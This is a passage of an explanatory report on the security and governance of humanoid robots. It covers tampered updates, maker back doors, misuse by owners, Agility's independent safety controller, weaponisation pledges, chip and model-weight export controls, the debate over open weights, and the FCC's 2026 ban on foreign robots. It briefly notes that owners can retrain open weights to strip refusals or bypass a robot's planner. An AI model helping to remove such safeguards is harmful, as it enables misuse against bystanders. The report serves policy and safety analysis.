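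Outsiders might also exploit the updates that a robot accepts from its maker. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) records that an unauthorised person could alter a Unitree update and the robot would still accept it. The flaw appeared to affect every model the company was selling in February 2026, but nobody had by then published a way to get an altered update onto customers' robots.

Antipov reports that the United States restricted Chinese humanoids in July 2026 over fears of hijacking, data theft and tampered updates. The fears are reasonable, since researchers have found weaknesses of all three kinds, but these weaknesses are not evidence that any government has used them.

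### Misuse by the owner

An owner could use a robot to do harm without hacking it, for example by sending it to film a neighbour, frighten a former partner or deliver drugs. Soldiers in two countries have already fixed weapons to Unitree robot dogs, so the hardware does not prevent harmful use.

Software offers limited protection against misuse by a robot's owner. A maker can train a planner to refuse harmful requests, but an owner can retrain the model if its weights are open, or bypass the planner by teleoperating the robot. The control policy can't prevent misuse either, because it carries a parcel the same way whatever is inside.

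For now, a person or a small drone would be better at most of these tasks, because small humanoids carry little and handle objects badly. A humanoid would appeal to criminals mainly because they could stay away from the scene. But if it fell over and was left behind, the police might recover its serial number and recordings. Better hands would make misuse more attractive but would not remove that risk.

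### How strong the evidence is

| Risk | Shown on real robots | Known harm | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying | Sensor data left a G1 without explicit consent | Loss of privacy, if the captured samples are typical | Use of the data by a foreign intelligence service |
| Seizure by an outsider | Researchers gained full control of several models | No confirmed attack on a member of the public | Large groups of hijacked robots |
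| Control kept by the maker | The Go1 had a back door | None confirmed | A government ordering a maker to use its access |
| Misuse by the owner | Soldiers armed civilian robot dogs | Unclear for private owners | Serious crimes by robots without an operator |

The uncertainty about private owners exists partly because security researchers' databases record flaws, and an owner can misuse a robot without exploiting one. Police and court records would be a better place to look for such misuse.

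Pearl (2026) notes in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* that clips of robots hurting people have become common on social media. Such clips are not evidence of hacking, because a robot that strikes someone at a demonstration may simply have moved badly.

A database of known security flaws suggests that attackers would have many opportunities. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched it on 2 December 2026. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., it lists 255 flaws specific to robots, 167 of which an attacker could exploit over a network without logging in. The group judged that 81 of the 255 could have serious physical effects. It found confirmed evidence of a fix for only half, compared with 90% for AI software, though some makers may have fixed flaws without saying so. These figures count known flaws, not attacks.

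### A safety controller separate from the model

Engineers can't prove that a learned policy will never make a dangerous movement, so some add a separate system that can override it. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company came to do this for its humanoid, Digit. The third generation had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit could fall if it lost contact with the controller. Next, they put a dedicated industrial computer on board to step in if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision.

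Digit also comes to a controlled stop before the power goes off, so that it does not fall. The company still kept its robots behind barriers.

Agility announced Digit 5 in September 2026 and plans to ship it in 2027. It designed the robot to work near people without barriers. When Digit detects people, it moves away, stops or sits down. The safety system does not need information about the policy's goal. If someone steps in front of a robot carrying a box, the system only has to detect that the person is too close. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that FORT Robotics is adding an independent layer that extends this detection beyond Digit's own sensors.

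The system is independent of the policy, but it still relies on AI. Digit 5 uses AI to detect people, and a detector can miss someone. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous movement once in 10,000 hours and the detector misses one person in 1,000. If the two failures are unrelated, they coincide once in 10 million hours. But if 1% of the dangerous movements come from something that also stops the detector from seeing people, such as dirt on a shared camera, they coincide about once in 900,000 hours, or 11 times as often.

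Real failure rates are hard to check. heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that an earlier Digit's safety functions met performance level d, which allows one dangerous failure every 1 million to 10 million hours. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Confirming even the weaker figure with 95% confidence would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, so the rating has to rest mainly on engineering analysis.

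The safety controller also can't stop a robot from spying, since the robot can film people while keeping a safe distance from them. The controller helps against a hijacker only if the hijacker can't reprogram it too. Agility and NVIDIA plan to inspect Digit's safety software and cybersecurity together before an outside body certifies the robot. The outside check matters because NVIDIA, one of the inspectors, supplies the computer that Digit 5 uses to detect people.

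### Speed limits, signed updates and stop buttons

Makers can also limit how fast a robot moves and how hard it pushes. A 35-kilogram humanoid moving at half a metre a second has about 4 joules of kinetic energy, so a collision would probably be mild. But a fall releases roughly 240 joules, which no limit on the motors can reduce. And however slowly the robot is moving, if it needs one second to stop, someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second will cover 1.6 metres in that time. The limits also have to be outside the software that an attacker could change.

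A signed update carries a digital signature that the robot checks before installing the update. This can keep out software from strangers, provided the maker keeps its signing key secret. It can't protect the owner from a harmful update issued by the maker, whether the harm is deliberate or accidental, because that update would also carry a valid signature.

Physical stop buttons are useful because they work whatever the reason for the robot's behaviour. Digit's operators carry one on a handheld pendant. But somebody has to be nearby, notice the danger and press the button in time. A stop button doesn't help people who don't know a robot is recording them, and an owner who intends harm will not press it.

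Víctor Mayoral-Vilches recommends that owners who can't wait for a manufacturer's fix connect Unitree robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and switch off Bluetooth. This makes the robot harder for attackers to reach and can keep its data from leaving the building. It also cuts the robot off from any model that runs on a remote computer, so the owner may have to give up some of the robot's capabilities for privacy.

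## Pledges, export controls and purchasing bans

Isolating a robot protects only the building where it is used. Companies and governments have also tried to set limits before robots are deployed, by restricting who may arm, export, buy or import them.

### The 2022 promise not to arm robots

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter about robots with weapons attached. Their central promise, quoted in Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022), was that "we will not weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots". The promise also covers the companies' software, and they agreed not to help anyone else arm the robots.

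Robert Playter, then head of Boston Dynamics, told Axios that he was worried about "makeshift efforts by individuals" to arm robots on general sale, according to The Robot Report. That worry helps to explain why the letter restricts weapons rather than military customers. The signatories did not object to technology that governments already use for defence and policing, and they promised to review customers' plans only when possible. The letter sets no penalty, and no outside body checks whether the companies comply.

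Soldiers in China and the United States have mounted weapons on Unitree robot dogs since the company made its pledge. There is no public evidence that Unitree fitted the weapons or helped the people who did, so neither case proves that it broke its word. Its sales to universities that supply the Chinese military are harder to judge, because the letter does not define "support".

Agility's Digit will carry no weapon when it inspects aircraft for the US Air Force, so that job is compatible with the letter. Ghost Robotics did not sign the letter; its robot dog had appeared at a trade show with a rifle on its back a year earlier.

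Figure set itself a stricter rule in its founder's original master plan, which rules out all military and defence work and any role that requires harming people. Figure would therefore have to turn down even Digit's inspection job. Foundation seeks military contracts and wants its humanoids to fight. Each policy suits the company's business, since Figure's best-known customer makes cars.

A company can also withdraw a pledge. In February 2025, Google, whose DeepMind division makes the Gemini Robotics models, revised its published principles to drop a promise not to develop AI for weapons. A pledge is useful evidence of what a company intends now, but a buyer or a government can't rely on it for the ten years that a robot might stay in service.

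### What export rules cover

Export controls have legal force. Many of them follow lists drawn up by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that includes the United States, most EU members and Russia, but not China. Members decide by consensus which dual-use goods to control, so any member can block an addition. Each member enforces the lists through its own law, because Wassenaar itself cannot stop a shipment.

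The lists cover robots with unusual features, such as resistance to heavy radiation, safety around explosive munitions or the ability to work above 30,000 metres. A separate munitions list covers robots specially designed for military use. However good its model is, an ordinary humanoid meets none of these descriptions.

US and EU rules partly fill this gap by restricting exports based on the buyer. The US Entity List names organisations that need a licence to receive even ordinary US goods, and the EU's rule for countries under an arms embargo also covers goods that are not on its control list. Both methods depend on the exporter knowing who the real customer is. That is feasible for an expensive military robot but much harder for a cheap robot dog that passes through several resellers.

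The rules on chips are much stricter. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to export its most powerful AI chips to China, and has revised the limits several times. In 2023 it extended them to the RTX 4090, a graphics card that can run π0, and NVIDIA responded with a slightly slower version for Chinese customers.

Robot models need few chips by AI standards. NVIDIA trained the largest SONIC controller on 128 GPUs in a week. A buyer who cannot get 100,000 restricted chips can probably get 128, or rent time on them abroad. Xiaomi's model ranked second on the RoboDojo leaderboard almost four years after the chip controls began, so the controls have not stopped Chinese developers from building leading robot models.

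Model weights have had less attention. In January 2025, the US government issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It announced in May that it would rescind the rule. Robot models were nowhere near the threshold anyway. A common estimate of the computation needed for training is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

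so a model with 5 billion parameters would have to learn from about 3.3 quadrillion tokens to reach 10²⁶. That is roughly 200 times the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained its Llama 3 language models. A threshold based on computing power therefore misses robot models almost by design, because what makes them useful is scarce data.

The US rule also exempted published weights. American export rules generally do not apply to software and technology that anyone can obtain, or to research that scientists intend to publish. The EU and Wassenaar lists have similar exemptions for the public domain and basic research. Without them, a professor might need a licence to put a paper online. But the exemptions mean export controls would not stop another company from building on published robot research, as Unitree's founder did with the American work on legs.

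### What governments can reach after a release

Anyone can download NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows people to use, change and sell the software if they keep the copyright notices and meet a few similar conditions. The licence doesn't limit what the software can be used for, and the permission is irrevocable. An army that retrained GR00T for a combat robot would not be breaking the licence.

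A stricter licence might do little to prevent military use. Meta's terms for Llama prohibited such use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on an early version. Meta called the use unauthorised, but it could not take the copy back and had little prospect of suing a military institute in Beijing. A few days later, Meta allowed American defence agencies to use Llama.

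After a model is published, governments can still control access to unreleased successors, private recordings, powerful chips, robot bodies and expert help. Under US arms-export law, an American engineer who helps a foreign army fit a model to an armed robot generally needs permission, even if every file is public. These controls matter because a downloaded robot model is far from a finished product.

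### The dispute over open weights

Supporters of open weights argue that outsiders find faults that developers miss or keep quiet about. LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, for example, could expose weaknesses because the models were available to run. Not every test needs open weights, since Nguyen and colleagues also tested closed models such as GPT-6 Astra. But researchers need the weights to find out why a model fails, for example by freezing one part and retraining another.

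Open models also let more companies compete. Figure built the first Helix on another developer's open model, and Foundation used Llama for planning. If every company had to train such a model itself, only the richest could enter the business, and buyers would depend on a few suppliers.

The same saving matters even more in poorer countries. Paying operators to record as much robot data as π0 was trained on would cost roughly $300,000, excluding the robots. Starting from open weights is far cheaper. In RoboColosseum, GR00T N1.7 did well on a low-cost arm after 100 demonstrations per task, which a modest university laboratory could record in days.

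Opponents of releasing the weights reply that an army gets the same savings. It can also remove any refusals that the developer trained into the model. A developer also has to consider what people may do with the weights years later, when better training methods exist. For instance, someone could improve old weights with a method like RECAP, in which a robot learns from practice.

The harm added by releasing a model depends on what other models are already available. Spirit, an open Chinese model, was near the top of the RoboArena ranking in mid-2026, so an American developer who withheld a comparable model would deny armies very little. The argument for withholding a model is stronger if it is clearly ahead of every open one.

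The case for publishing today's models seems stronger than the case for withholding them. Publication already benefits research and small developers, and the models still fail at most unfamiliar tasks. This balance could change if a developer built a model that worked reliably in unfamiliar buildings. That developer could reasonably delay release and test the model with selected outsiders first, since publication cannot be undone.

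### American limits on foreign robots

The most important American restriction came from the Federal Communications Commission, or FCC (2026), which authorises equipment that emits radio waves. On 28 July 2026, it added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that the government considers an unacceptable security risk. The government cited the risks of spying, remote hijacking and dependence on foreign suppliers.

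Equipment on the list cannot get a new authorisation, which most electronic devices need before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. The FCC's *Fact Sheet* (2026) defines the category as mobile robots, such as humanoids and quadrupeds, so it excludes factory arms bolted to the floor. Shops can keep selling robot models that already have authorisation, and owners can keep using them. The list applies to devices, so it does not stop an American company from running a downloaded Chinese AI model on an American robot.

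The ban names no country, but the common reading, reported in Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, is that it is aimed mainly at China. It covers far more than Chinese robots. According to Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, a robot counts as "foreign-produced" unless its maker builds it in the United States and more than 65% of the cost of its components is domestic. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. A new robot dog built in Switzerland by ANYbotics, a Swiss company that signed the 2022 letter, would fall under the ban. So would a new humanoid assembled in Ohio with 40% of its component costs going to foreign suppliers.

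The Pentagon can exempt a robot from the ban, but the applicant must commit to a plan to move production to the United States, according to *Covered List Roundup* (Wiley, 2026). That condition is hard to justify on security grounds alone, because moving a factory does not fix a Bluetooth flaw. The ban is evidently also meant to build up an American industry.

The FCC has since made exceptions. One waiver (FCC, 2026) lets makers keep sending software updates to already authorised robots, which allows security fixes but also preserves the makers' access to the robots. In October, the agency allowed hardware changes to an already authorised robot for the first time. It made this exception for Intel, which uses foreign-made robots in its factories, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*.

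The FCC's action does not affect what the federal government buys. Congress has several proposals to fill that gap:

- The U.S. Senate's *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026), from the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Chuck Schumer, would prohibit federal agencies from buying or operating certain ground robots from foreign adversaries. It went to the Senate's homeland security committee on 26 March, and wtfvote.us' *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026) recorded no further step by June. The House version, also called the *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026), went to the oversight committee on 2 April. Neither appears to have become law.
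- The Humanoid ROBOT Act, from November 2025, would extend a similar ban on humanoids to federal contractors, according to NTD's *Senators Move to Ban Chinese Robots From Federal Government Use*.
- Section 163 of the House's annual defence bill would have stopped the Pentagon from buying, leasing or operating humanoids linked to countries such as China, Russia and Iran, as Chen (2026), in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*, reported in July. The ban is missing from the procurement title of the later U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. Negotiators may have dropped it or moved it to another part of the bill.

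In *As Chinese Robotics Industry Surges, Senate Considers Limited Federal Procurement Ban* (2026), the FDD, a foundation that favours a hard line on China, calls the Cotton–Schumer bill only a potential first step. A fourth proposal, the GUARD Act, would cover the whole American market. It would require security agencies to review humanoids and robot dogs from adversary countries and would automatically restrict any they had not reviewed within a year, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security fears* (2026). The FCC made this proposal largely redundant by restricting new models from every foreign country without individual reviews.

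A family cannot buy a new model of Chinese humanoid that lacks authorisation, but the FCC's rule would not stop an Army laboratory from buying it. That may be sensible if the laboratory wants to study a rival's robots, but a humanoid that walks around a military base every day should face tighter restrictions than one in a home.

### Who could cut off whom

Chinese companies made about 95% of the humanoids shipped in 2025, by BofA's count. Estimates for the first half of 2026 range from 78% to 97%. The lower figure comes from the research company IDC, which counted more than 19,000 Chinese shipments (TechNode, *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1*, 2026). The higher figure comes from a Chinese industry committee (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026).

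The counts cannot all be right unless they use different definitions of a humanoid. IDC's numbers imply about 24,000 robots worldwide. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) cites a third count, by Counterpoint Research, in which AgiBot's 9,700 humanoids made up 43.1% of the market. That implies a total of about 22,500, close to IDC's, so the committee's 40,000 looks too high or includes machines the others leave out. China leads on all of these counts.

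Companies shipped more than 38,000 humanoids worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint figures reported in Yicai's *机构：2026年第三季度全球人形机器人出货量超1.6万台* (2026). Most of the third-quarter growth came from robots that serve the public in places such as theme parks and shops. The US Army and American factories could do without such robots, so China's share of shipments overstates what it would gain by refusing to sell complete robots.

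China's lead in production also limits what Western governments can achieve. Export controls on American or European humanoids would withhold robots that China already makes in larger numbers. An import ban can deny Chinese companies some customers, but so far they have others. Unitree's revenue rose by 70% in the third quarter of 2026, to 665 million yuan (about $100 million), even though the FCC's ban began in July. This growth is only weak evidence about the ban's effect, because the ban doesn't cover existing models.

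China has more leverage over parts. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them. Elon Musk said that month that the rules were affecting production of Tesla's Optimus, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets would not be used for military purposes. Ghost Robotics has had trouble replacing Chinese magnets. In December 2024, China also banned exports of controlled dual-use items to the US military.

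China seems to have no licensing rule specifically for robot models or ordinary humanoids. Its drone rules suggest what one might look like. China requires exporters to get licences for certain drones and components, and since 2023 it has prohibited them from selling any civilian drone they know is for military use. A similar rule for humanoids would be easy to write, but it would have the same weakness as the Western rules, because an exporter may honestly not know where a resold robot ends up.

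### Which controls have worked

| Control on | What it can do | Where it fails | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished robots | Keep new models off a market | Older models, resale, federal buyers | The US ban is too recent to judge |
| Parts | Slow production where suppliers are few | New suppliers appear in time | Trouble at Tesla and Ghost Robotics |
| Chips | Limit very large training runs | Robot models need few chips | Xiaomi still ranks near the top |
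| Models | Keep unreleased weights private | Published copies are permanent | Llama's licence did not stop military use |
| Data | Protect a company's own recordings | Rivals can record their own | Xiaomi recorded over 100,000 hours |
| Use | Separate harmful work from harmless work | Armies and criminals hide what they do | Little that outsiders can check |

Export controls on parts have the best evidence of working, though only in the sense that they have delayed identifiable companies. They work because each robot needs its own magnets, whereas model weights can be copied, and because few factories outside China make the strongest magnets. The effect will probably fade as other countries build such factories, which takes years.

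A magnet shortage, however, delays warehouse robots as much as armed ones, and no public case shows that it kept a weapon off a battlefield. Chip controls are similarly indiscriminate, and they are also weaker for robots. Only rules on use can permit Digit to inspect an aircraft while forbidding a humanoid to shoot. To enforce such rules, governments would need records of what each robot did and inspectors with access to those records. Armies have so far offered outsiders neither the records nor the access.
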